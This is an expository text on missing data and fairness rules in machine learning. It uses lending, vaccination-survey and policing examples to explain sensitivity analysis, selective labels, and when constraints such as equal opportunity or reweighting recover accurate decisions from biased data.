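Sensitivity analysis falls between reporting a single estimate and reporting the widest possible range. The analyst uses a number to describe how the missing cases might differ from the others, and reports the results for a range of values that seem credible.

In group B, a repayer is a quarter as likely as a defaulter to enter the data, but the lender doesn't know this ratio. The last column assumes that group A's borrowers are typical of group A.

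| Repayer's chance relative to defaulter's | Weight of each repayer | Weight of each defaulter | Repayment rate in group B | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 12.7% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 22.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 36.8% | 79.4% |
| 1/2 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 53.8% | 82.8% |
| 1/4 | 20 | 5 | 70.0% | 86.0% |

All five sets of weights give group B the right total of 200. People who disagree about the overall rate can use the table to find which assumption they disagree on. For example, someone who thinks the rate is above 85% has to believe that repayers were less than a third as likely as defaulters to enter the data, and others can ask why they believe that.

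The range of credible values has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from other lenders or interviews with people who turned down a loan. If nobody can defend a range, the analysis is only as informative as Manski's bounds. Trying a few values close to 1 because they seem moderate would have missed the truth here.

### Large surveys that overestimated vaccination

People rarely find out later what the missing cases were like. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected counts of the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of American adults from January to May 2021 with those counts. None of the surveys used the counts in its weights.

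| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical number of responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Recruited from | Active Facebook users | Households with a known email address or mobile number | A panel recruited by post, with internet access provided where needed |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, and party in some waves |
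| Overestimate in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey put the vaccination rate at 70% at the end of May, according to Harvard (2021), when the CDC's figure was 53%.

Some of the error came from variables left out of the weighting. In March, people with no education beyond high school made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the Facebook survey's respondents after weighting, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The Household Pulse was weighted by education, which raised this group's share from 14% to the correct 39%, but its vaccination estimate was still off by 14 points in May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in a rural area also mattered. Neither of the two large surveys included a question about party, so neither could be weighted by it.

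Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weighting variables. When the researchers reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age group and gender, its error rose by one point, to a 2-point overestimate of vaccination. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 11 points at the same time.

A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains how such large samples could be so far off:

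error = correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and the correlation is between being vaccinated and having an answer in the data. With about 250 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is 31.6, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable near 50% is 0.5. A correlation of 0.011, which most researchers would treat as zero, therefore produces an error of 17 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

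Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied on behalf of the team that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to detect changes and compare places. By early May its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.8), and by the summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank them as accurately. They also noted that some respondents may have answered wrongly, which the formula can't distinguish from biased selection. The reply is convincing about ranking states but weaker on changes over time, because the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

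Similar errors occurred in Germany and India. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 surveys overestimated the rate by a statistically significant amount. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while one with about 2,700 was off by 14.

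### When a biased decision determines who is in the data

In bail and policing, as in lending, a human decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases them, and police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying something illegal only if they search that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

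*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that a model trained on such data can reverse the decision-makers' prejudices, though many people expect it to copy them. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 loan applicants, all with identical files. In each group, 50 applicants make a good impression at interview, and 90% of them would repay. The other 50 make a bad impression, and 60% of them would repay. The officers approve everyone in group A, but because they are prejudiced against group B, they approve only its members who make a good impression. Nobody records the impressions. What a model learns from these data depends on what the lender trains it to predict.

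| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment, trained on approved applicants | 75% | 90% |
| Approval, trained on all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting rejected applicants as defaulters | 75% | 45% |
| True repayment rate | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, prejudice against group B makes the model favour that group. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". In the second and third rows, the model inherits the prejudice. Weighting wouldn't correct the bias in the first row. If each of the 50 approved people in group B counted twice, the group would have its proper share of the data, but its repayment rate would still be 90%.

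Their theorem covers police searches. Prejudiced officers search members of the disfavoured group on weaker suspicion, so the people they search in that group are less likely to be carrying contraband, and a model trained on the results rates the group as less risky. The proof assumes that the officers have useful information that isn't in the data, that their prejudice consists of a lower threshold for searching one group, and that the recorded outcomes are accurate. It also assumes that the model knows each person's group. If it doesn't, the prejudice can make the model rate the disfavoured group as either more or less risky.

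Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with records of searches in New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, then simulated prejudice by deleting the results of some searches, using different thresholds for black and white pedestrians. They kept half of the searches each time, and varied the proportion involving black pedestrians from 80% to 95%. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model trained on search results put fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models trained to predict the search itself, or to treat people who weren't searched as carrying nothing, put more black pedestrians in that half. Because the prejudice was simulated, the results show how the mechanism works on realistic data but don't measure how biased the police records are.

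Bail raises the same problem as lending. If judges require stronger evidence of good character from one group before releasing its members, those released will be safer than the group as a whole, and a model trained on them will underestimate the group's risk. Recording detained defendants as having committed no crime would lower the estimate further, whereas counting rejected loan applicants as defaulters makes their group look riskier. The same prejudice can therefore lead to opposite errors, depending on how the missing outcomes are filled in.

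The error in the example above favours group B, but it is still an error, because the lender would expect 10% of all the group's applicants to default when 25% would. You also can't tell from a history of discrimination whether the error favours a group or counts against it. In the example at the start of this section, the good risks in group B went elsewhere, so its borrowers looked worse than its applicants.

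Checks for discrimination can have the same problem. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with a European job platform with over 10 million candidates to design a way to monitor whether its algorithm treats groups fairly. The platform needs to know candidates' ethnicity and other sensitive traits, but many are reluctant to share them, and the researchers warn that the resulting samples may be small and biased. In their design, an independent organisation asks for the information only after candidates have learned the outcome of their application, so that nobody feels pressured to share it. But if rejection makes one group less willing to answer than another, the platform will misjudge how often it rejects each group.

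### Finding out about the missing cases

Manski writes that when several models fit the data equally well, the only ways to choose between their predictions about unobserved cases are to judge which model is more plausible or to collect data where the predictions differ.

A lender can estimate how many of its rejected applicants would repay by approving some of them at random. Suppose the lender normally approves 60% of applicants, and 90% of those borrowers repay. If it also lends to 100 randomly chosen rejects and 50 repay, the repayment rate among all rejects is probably between 40% and 60%. The rate for all applicants is then probably between 70% and 78%. Without the random loans, it could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The random loans can include up to 50 bad ones, which harm both the lender and the people who default.

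Random release is harder to justify for defendants whom a judge considers dangerous. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones, as with the two loan officers. The researchers still need an assumption about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

Researchers can follow up a random sample of the people who didn't respond to a survey, using phone calls, visits or payments. Suppose 40% of people didn't respond, and 80% of those followed up then answer. Because the sample was random, only a fifth of the 40% is still unrepresented, so the gap between Manski's limits shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, apart from sampling error.

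Independent records can replace the survey answers, but they contain errors too. When Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 5% in the CDC's counts, they put the Facebook survey's error between 14 and 20 percentage points. Records can also be used to weight survey answers. Since June 2021, another American survey panel, AP–NORC, has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination figures. This removes the error in the vaccination rate by design. It removes errors in other answers, such as whether unvaccinated people are willing to get a vaccine, only if the people missing from the survey would answer like respondents with the same vaccination status.

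The right remedy depends on why cases are missing. If creditworthy applicants in group B turned down the lender's offers, approving more applicants at random won't show how they would have repaid, because they will turn those loans down too. The lender would need credit bureau records, which would show whether they repaid the loans they took elsewhere.

### When an assumption becomes a value choice

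The assumption that repayers were a quarter as likely as defaulters to enter the lender's data is a factual claim about what 181 people would have done, not a preference. It can be false, even though the lender's data can't show whether it is. A credit bureau may know how many of the 181 repaid similar loans. A developer who would change the weights after seeing the bureau's records is attempting an accuracy correction, even if nobody ever obtains those records.

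Sometimes no such records exist. For example, nobody can observe how a person who never borrowed would have repaid. Evidence about similar people, such as those a lender approved at random, can still make some answers more credible than others. Without such evidence, we can say only that the repayment rate lies within some range, and that uncertainty doesn't justify choosing whichever figure we prefer.

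Preferring an assumption because of what will happen if people adopt it is a value choice. Suppose the lender thinks that between 36.8% and 70% of group B would repay, and lending to the group breaks even if 60% repay. An executive proposes assuming 70%, because wrongly refusing a whole group would be worse than losing money. This is Rudner's point about the consequences of error. The executive's concern may be a good reason to lend, but it isn't evidence that 70% would repay.

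Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that decision-makers can keep the whole range and combine it with an explicit rule for deciding under uncertainty, such as choosing the option whose worst mistake is smallest. If the lender lends and only 36.8% repay, it ends up 23.2 points below break-even. If it refuses and 70% would have repaid, it has passed up loans that were 10 points above break-even. If only money counts, it should refuse. If it considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as an equally large financial loss, the second mistake counts as 30 points and it should lend. The factor of three is a value judgement that others can see and dispute, and it doesn't change the estimate of how many people would repay. This is close to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave the decision to others, except that the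 lender reports a range because it can't defend a single probability.

Manski also criticises researchers who choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they have already settled on. A developer does this when they try several assumptions about missing cases and keep the one that gives the most welcome result for group B, even if each assumption was a reasonable conjecture.

Developers choose assumptions about missing data more often for convenience than for advocacy. Many assume that data is missing at random because the standard methods require that assumption or because it seems simpler. Manski sees no good reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and for group B the simple assumption gave a repayment rate of 36.8% instead of 70%. The assumption that both groups would repay at the same rate is also a conjecture about the missing data, as long as developers would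 give it up if records showed otherwise.

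## When a fairness rule recovers the truth

A lender that believes two groups of borrowers would repay at the same rate can use that belief to find errors in its data. If its records show that half of group A repaid but only a quarter of group B did, and the records for group A are sound, then the data must contain too few repayers from group B or list some of them as defaulters. The lender can respond by giving group B's repayers more weight, or by requiring the trained model to treat the groups alike in some respect. Either step can make the model more accurate if the belief is true, and less accurate if it is false.

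### Three fairness rules

Developers can ask for equal treatment in several ways. These rules are among the most common:

- **Demographic parity** requires the model to approve the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity** requires it to approve the same share of each group's repayers.
- **Equalised odds** requires equal opportunity and also that the model approve the same share of each group's defaulters.

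Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 in group B. A perfect model approves only those 80 people. It satisfies equal opportunity because it approves every repayer in both groups, and equalised odds because it also approves no defaulters. But it approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, which violates demographic parity. To comply, the lender would have to approve 20 defaulters in group B, turn down 20 repayers in group A, or do some of each. If both groups had the same repayment rate, a perfect model would satisfy all three rules.

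### A model of biased data

People usually defend fairness rules as goals. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked instead whether such rules can help a developer who cares only about accuracy but has biased data. They describe how the data arises in five steps:

1. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and group A the rest.
2. Each group has a best possible decision rule, given what the files show. It approves the same share p of both groups.
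3. Even the best rule makes mistakes. Each person's true outcome differs from the rule's prediction with probability η, which is below one half and the same in both groups.
4. Each positive example from group B (someone who would repay) stays in the data with probability β. All other examples stay.
5. Each remaining positive example from group B gets a negative label with probability ν.

Steps 2 and 3 give both groups a base rate of p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. The developer sees only the data from step 5 and wants to find the best rule from step 2. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

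In their main illustration, p is 1/2, η and β are both 1/3, and all labels are correct. Suppose a lender has 1,800 applicants in group A and 900 in group B, and call a file "promising" if the best rule would approve it. Group B then looks like this:

| Files in group B | Would repay | Would default | Share who would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promising, all applicants | 300 | 150 | 67% |
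| Unpromising, all applicants | 150 | 300 | 33% |
| Promising, in the data | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Unpromising, in the data | 50 | 300 | 14% |

In the data, defaulters outnumber repayers even among group B applicants with promising files, so a model trained to make as few errors as possible rejects everyone in the group.

Giving each repayer from group B a weight of 3, which is 1/β, restores the original proportions. The lender can work out this weight if it knows that the base rates are equal and that only repayers are missing. Group A has one repayer for every defaulter, while group B's data has 150 repayers and 450 defaulters, so each of group B's repayers has to count three times. Any weight between 1.5 and 6 leads to the right decisions, because it makes repayers the majority among promising files and leaves them a minority among unpromising ones, but only a weight of 3 also gives the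 right probabilities.

### How equal opportunity finds the right rule

The lender could also leave the data unweighted and choose the decision rule that makes the fewest errors on it while satisfying equal opportunity.

| Whom the lender approves | Errors in group A | Errors in group B's data | Total | Equal opportunity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promising applicants in both groups | 600 | 200 | 800 | Yes |
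| Promising applicants in group A only | 600 | 150 | 750 | No |
| Nobody | 900 | 150 | 1,050 | Yes |
| Everybody | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | Yes |

The first row is the best rule. It approves two thirds of the repayers in group A (600 of 900) and two thirds of those in group B's data (100 of 150), because the missing repayers were as likely to have promising files as the others. Rejecting all of group B would avoid 50 errors, but equal opportunity would then require the lender to reject all of group A's repayers too, which would add 300 errors. The lender therefore arrives at the best rule without knowing β.

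Blum and Stangl prove that this works when only positives are missing, as long as

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β − η] > 0

The left side compares rejecting everyone with using the best rule. In group A, a share 1 − η of promising applicants would repay and a share η would default, so rejecting them all adds 1 − 2η errors per promising applicant. In group B, only a share β of the repayers are left in the data, so rejecting the promising applicants adds (1 − η)β − η errors, which can be negative. The factors 1 − r and r weight the groups by size. In the example, the sum is 2/9 − 1/27 = 5/27, so the lender recovers the best rule. If group B were half the population, with η at 0.4 and β at 0.1, the sum would be −0.07 and the lender would reject everyone.

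Their full theorem also covers mislabelling and missing negatives. If β₊ and β₋ are the chances that a positive and a negative example from group B stay in the data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality makes the best rule better than rejecting everyone, and the second makes it better than approving everyone. The factor 1 − 2ν appears because each mislabelled positive removes one positive and adds one negative. Blum and Stangl show that no other rule does better by proving that the lender can turn any rule that satisfies equal opportunity into a mixture of the best rule and one of these two extremes without adding errors. The number of errors changes linearly with the mixing proportion, so it is lowest at either the best rule or the extreme.

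If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold no matter how much of group B's data is missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain. The lender can therefore recover from severe bias against a small group, because group A's data is accurate and plentiful.

### Which methods work against which bias

Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with equalised odds and with a simple form of reweighting, which weights group B's positive examples so that the group's base rate matches group A's.

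| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Missing examples and mislabelled positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | Works under the condition above | Works under a similar condition | Works if both inequalities hold |
| Equalised odds | Works under the same condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

Equalised odds fails under mislabelling because the data lists some good applicants as defaulters. When the best rule approves them, it appears to approve more defaulters in group B than in group A, so the lender has to discard that rule.

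Reweighting corrects for mislabelling in the lender's decisions, but not in its estimates of repayment rates. Suppose all 900 people in group B are in the data, but half of the 450 repayers are labelled as defaulters. The data again shows one repayer for every three defaulters, so the lender again uses a weight of 3. After weighting, repayers make up 60% of the promising files and 37.5% of the unpromising ones. The true figures are 67% and 33%, but the lender still approves the right people.

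Reweighting fails when the two kinds of bias offset each other in the recorded repayment rate. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group B would repay, the base rate in group A is also 25%, and applicants' files predict repayment perfectly. The data includes all of group B's repayers but only a third of its defaulters, and it mislabels half of the repayers as defaulters. It therefore lists 50 repayers and 150 defaulters, a rate of 25%, which matches group A's, so the lender sees nothing to correct. But half of the 100 people whose files predict repayment are labelled as defaulters, and with slightly more mislabelling the model would reject all of group B. Equal opportunity still leads to the best rule, because under it, rejecting group B's repayers would mean rejecting group A's too.

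A model that predicts repayment perfectly can still fail demographic parity when records are missing from the data. If half of each group would repay but half of group B's repayers are missing, the perfect model approves 50% of group A and only 33% of the records from group B. A lender that requires demographic parity on this data would have to reject that model.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reach a more favourable result and prove exactly when demographic parity recovers the best rule. The two pairs of researchers seem to disagree because they count different things. Sharma and Deshpande measure approval rates over each group's original mix of files, before any examples drop out. A developer who has only the surviving records can't measure these rates, but a lender that has kept every application can, and will find that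 the best rule approves half of each group.

When labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the best rule still approves the same share of both groups, because mislabelling doesn't change anyone's file. If there is no noise and r × ν is below one half, that rule also makes fewer errors on the data than rejecting everyone. Blum and Stangl are therefore too pessimistic when they write that demographic parity has similar limitations in this case.

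### Several worlds behind one dataset

All these results assume equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings. The lender's data often can't show whether the rates are equal.

Suppose the data lists 50% of group A as qualified and 30% of group B, with 210 qualified and 490 unqualified people in group B. At least four situations would produce these records:

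| People in group B | Truly qualified | What happened to the data | Weight needed on each recorded positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 980 | 490 (50%) | Only 3/7 of the qualified are in it | 7/3 |
| 700 | 210 (30%) | Nothing | 1 |
| 980 | 294 (30%) | 5/7 of both the qualified and the unqualified are in it | 1 |
| 700 | 350 (50%) | 140 qualified people have the wrong label | 7/3 to match group A's base rate |

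In the first row, a weight of 7/3 is a valid accuracy correction. In the second row it is a mistake, because it makes the data show a base rate of 50% in a group where the true rate is 30%. The model then gives an applicant with a 40% chance of being qualified a score of 61%. A lender that approves everyone who scores above 50% would approve people in group B whose true chance of being qualified is just over 30%, while requiring 50% in group A.

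Equal opportunity doesn't avoid the problem, since training on the same data with the same rule gives the same model whether or not the records are complete. In the earlier example with 600 records from group B, equal opportunity led the lender to approve the promising applicants. If those records are complete, these applicants have only a 40% chance of repaying, so the most accurate policy is to reject everyone in group B. Following the fairness rule leads the lender to make 50 more errors. There may be moral reasons to accept those errors, but the lender can't justify the rule by saying it improves accuracy.

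*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows that this ambiguity exists for any dataset if selection can depend on both the outcome and the group. Some selection process could always have produced the data from a population with equal base rates, so the data alone cannot prove that the base rates differ.

A lender can sometimes rule out mislabelling, however. In the table's last row, 40% of group B's qualified people have the wrong label. If that mislabelling is random, no type of applicant in group B can have a recorded share of qualified people above 60%. If 90% of the group's applicants with doctorates have a positive label, something else must explain the gap. Favier and colleagues give an example with 63 men and 37 women. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. The men's labels therefore show no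 sign of random mislabelling, and their true rate must be the recorded 71%. Even allowing for random mislabelling, the women's true rate could be at most 41%. If mislabelling is the only problem, and we treat the proportions in this small dataset as exact, the true rates can't be equal.

They also consider the assumption that people with identical files are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. This allows the base rates to differ if the files do. If selection then depends only on outcome and group, the ratio between the two groups' odds of a positive label must be the same for every kind of file. In one of their examples, the odds for men are 3/4 with a master's degree and 1 with a doctorate, and the odds for women are 1/2 and 2/3. The women's odds are two thirds of the men's for both degrees, so the data fits. If the ratios differed, the lender would know that one of its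 assumptions was false. Equal ratios don't prove the assumptions, though, because the groups' true odds of being qualified might differ by that factor.

### Evidence from outside the data

The lender could test each of the four situations against data. If a headcount shows 700 people in group B, nobody is missing, which rules out the first and third rows. A count of 980 would rule out the second and fourth rows but leave open whether the true rate is 50% or 30%.

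The lender could decide between those cases by following up a random sample of the whole group. In a sample of 100, it should expect about 50 people to be qualified in the first case and about 30 in the third, give or take 5. It could test for mislabelling by re-examining the 490 people with a negative label. In the last row, 29% of them are actually qualified.

The lender can learn from application files even without outcomes. In the example with 900 applicants, half of group B's files are promising, but only 42% of those in the data are. If selection depends only on the outcome, the lender can use label-shift methods to estimate the true base rate from this difference.

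If the lender sees outcomes only for people it accepts, a follow-up means accepting some applicants at random. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that learning from these applicants with inverse-probability weights can be unstable when their chances of acceptance are small.

Independent records can also support the assumption that base rates are equal across groups. Blum and Stangl mention alleged crimes that seem to be about equally common in each group but have widely different arrest rates. A developer who assumes equal base rates because of such evidence is using a fact about the population that is missing from the arrest data.

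### Other distributions and other errors

Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also show that the noise can vary between people, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the base rates remain equal.

The proof shows why the original model tolerates so much bias. In the lender's example, every applicant has either a 67% or a 33% chance of repaying, so any cutoff between those values leads to the same decisions, and biased data can move the cutoff a long way without changing who gets a loan. Real applicants' chances fill the whole range, so even a small shift changes the decision for somebody. For such data, Sharma and Deshpande prove a weaker result about the best classifier that may leave uncertain cases undecided. If that classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides,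 training with equal opportunity recovers its decisions on them, under the same two inequalities. Another of their theorems covers any set of candidate models, but it also assumes that the true solution is already fair: the most accurate model must satisfy equal opportunity, and it must stay the most accurate if the data changes slightly.

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) study a firm that scores each person and sets a cutoff for each group. They examine separately whether a rule trained on biased data still meets its fairness requirement on accurate data, and whether it still leads to the right decisions. When some qualified people in group B are wrongly labelled unqualified, a rule trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity still does so on accurate data. But the cutoffs in both groups are higher than they would be with accurate labels, so the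 firm turns away people it would otherwise have accepted, and it earns less. A rule trained to approve equal shares of unqualified people in each group, which equalised odds requires in addition to equal opportunity, no longer does so on accurate data.

Different rules work better for other errors. If the data lists some unqualified people in group A as qualified, a model that satisfies demographic parity on that data still satisfies it on accurate data, but the same generally isn't true of equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl's results exclude this case because they assume that group A's data is accurate. If the features are wrong, for instance because a test understates the ability of everyone in group B, all three rules that Liao and Naghizadeh studied generally fail.

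One study tested mislabelling on US credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates of black and white borrowers as the truth and then lowering the apparent rates for black borrowers. A lender that maximised profit on the altered data would have stopped lending to black applicants at fairly low levels of bias. Every fairness rule tested prevented this. But under the rule about equal shares of unqualified people, the gap between the groups on accurate data grew from under 1 percentage point to about 4. That rule could also increase the lender's profits, at times above those of a lender with no fairness rule. A rule can therefore improve decisions without delivering the equality it was meant to guarantee.

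Equal opportunity can also fail when some repayers are more likely than others to be missing from the data. Blum and Stangl assume that repayers with promising and unpromising files are equally likely to drop out. Suppose instead that competitors attract the promising ones, so that the 150 repayers left in group B's data include 60 with promising files and 90 with unpromising ones. The best rule now approves 40% of group B's repayers in the data and 67% of group A's. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, so it excludes the best rule even though the true base rates are equal. Reweighting happens to do better here, because a weight of 3 still makes repayers a majority among promising files and a minority among the others.

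### Learning the weights from the fairness rule

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) developed a method that automatically finds weights for biased labels. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness rule, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels stayed as close to the truth as possible while introducing a certain amount of bias. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under these assumptions, the true odds of a positive label equal the recorded odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the fairness rule and some number λ.

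For demographic parity with one disadvantaged group, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far the group's rate of positive predictions falls short of the overall rate.
3. Increase λ in proportion to the shortfall, and give each positive example in the group e^λ times the weight of a negative one.
4. Retrain the model and repeat from step 2.

Jiang and Nachum prove that if the assumptions hold and λ is right, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of cases. But the procedure looks for weights that satisfy the fairness rule even if the true labels don't, so equal rates at the end of a run are no evidence that the true rates were equal.

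Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how well the method can work when the assumption is true. They took a standard set of images and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training examples to "2". They then asked for a model that predicts "2" for 10% of images, the rate in the correct labels.

| Training method | Accuracy on correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
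| Biased labels, reweighted | 96.16% |
| Correct labels | 97.85% |

Reweighting closed about four fifths of the gap, but the experimenters had told the algorithm the correct rate. If a developer had wrongly believed that 20% of the digits were twos and set that as the target, the algorithm would have adjusted the weights to match it.

Jiang and Nachum also tried their method on datasets with no second set of labels. When predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, enforcing demographic parity between sexes and races raised the error from 14.15% to 16.51%, and enforcing equal opportunity raised it to 14.46%. When predicting which communities have high crime rates, demographic parity raised the error from 11.62% to 30.06%. These errors are measured against the recorded labels, so we can't tell from them alone whether the model got worse or the labels were wrong. For the income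 labels to be wrong in this way, the records would have to misstate how many women and men earned over $50,000. If the developer instead believes that incomes ought to be equal, the equal rate is a value target.

### Tests with more accurate labels

To separate these explanations, researchers can train models on biased labels and then measure accuracy against better ones. Wick and colleagues did this in 2019 with synthetic data. According to Favier and colleagues, Wick's team created a population with equal base rates, added label and selection bias, and trained models on the result. Models trained with a fairness method were more accurate on the original data than models trained without one. The experiment shows that an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy can come from biased test labels. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built equal base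 rates into their population.

Favier and colleagues add that biased data can distort measures of fairness as well as accuracy. When selection works against one group and not the other, even a model that gives everyone their true probability will usually appear to violate demographic parity on the selected data. Similarly, the lender's best rule approves half of group B's applicants but only 42% of those in the data. A developer who adjusts the model until that gap closes will move its predictions away from the true probabilities.

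Lenders and Calders (2023) published one of the few real datasets with two sets of labels. It covers the school performance of 856 students and contains both their actual results and other people's guesses of those results. In *ABCFair* (2024), Defrance, Buyl and De Bie trained models on the guesses, using a range of fairness methods, and tested them against both sets of labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who had only the guesses would have chosen the wrong method.

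This is the best evidence that a fairness rule can undo bias in labels that real people produced. But it comes from one small dataset, in which the biased labels were guesses rather than, say, a bank's records of who repaid. Defrance and colleagues also say that some bias probably remains in the actual results.

In contrast, they consider the labels in their US census data free of label bias. In one task, a model without any fairness method was 78.8% accurate, and one group's rate of positive predictions differed from the overall rate by half. The most successful method reduced the largest difference to a tenth, and accuracy fell to 77.5%. The loss was small, but the fairness rule had no wrong labels to correct, and the model didn't become more accurate.

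### When equality is evidence

A fairness rule improves accuracy when it supplies a true fact that the data lacks. In the digits experiment, that fact was the 10% rate. In Blum and Stangl's model, the same proportion of both groups would repay, and the files predict repayment equally well for each group. Knowing this lets the lender use group A's data to correct group B's.

Facts other than equal base rates can also determine the correct weight. If a follow-up study found that 40% of group B were qualified, against 30% in the data, and that only qualified people were missing, the correct weight for the group's qualified members would be (0.4/0.6)/(0.3/0.7), or about 1.56. A developer who insisted on demographic parity would use 7/3, which is too high, while leaving the data alone would keep the weight at 1, which is too low. Neither equal base rates nor the recorded rates should be assumed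 correct without evidence, such as a survey or a random follow-up.

A developer without such evidence can train one model with the 7/3 weight and one without it, and report the results of both until a follow-up is possible. If the follow-up finds that 30% of group B are qualified, a developer who keeps the 7/3 weight has a value target and needs to argue for equal outcomes as a goal.

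## Training for a world that does not exist

If a follow-up finds unequal outcomes and a developer still insists on equal ones, the developer is training for a world that does not exist. One common way to do this uses only four weights.

### Four weights that make the sexes equal

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call their method reweighing. It gives each example from group a with outcome y the weight

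w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of such examples that the data would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it does contain. Suppose a firm has records of 50 men, of whom it hired 30, and 50 women, of whom it hired 10. Half of the applicants are women and the firm hired 40% of all applicants, so hired women would make up 20% of the records if sex and hiring were unrelated. They make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 2.

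| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Women hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

If the records are complete and the model is supposed to predict whom the firm hires, these weights correct nothing, because the firm did hire 60% of the men and 20% of the women. They would correct a missing-data problem if files had been lost in a particular, odd pattern. For example, the firm might have hired 30 and rejected 45 applicants of each sex, then lost the files of 20 hired women, 5 rejected women and 25 rejected men.

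More plausibly, the model should predict who is suitable for the job, and the firm misjudged some applicants. The weights then give the right rates only if 40% of the men and 40% of the women are suitable. If the firm judged the men correctly and 60% of the women were suitable too, the two rates would be equal, but each hired woman should have a weight of 3, each rejected woman 0.5, and each man 1. Kamiran and Calders keep the overall rate fixed because a bank can make only so many loans and a university has only so many places, but these limits don't affect how many applicants are suitable.

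Kamiran and Calders recommend their methods both where equal rates may be true and where they probably aren't. In one scenario, researchers visit hospitals in different regions and record whether patients are anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, patients there will look more anxious. Equalising the rates is an accuracy correction if patients are equally anxious everywhere. In another scenario, a bank uses ethnicity as a stand-in for whether relatives would help a borrower who lost their job. They accept that this makes the bank's predictions more accurate, but object that it is unethical and illegal. Equal rates are a value target here, although the formula is the same in both scenarios.

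They also calculated what equality costs when the recorded outcomes are correct. If a perfect model has to close the gap between two groups without changing the overall rate, its accuracy falls by at least

2 × (share of group A) × (share of group B) × (size of the gap)

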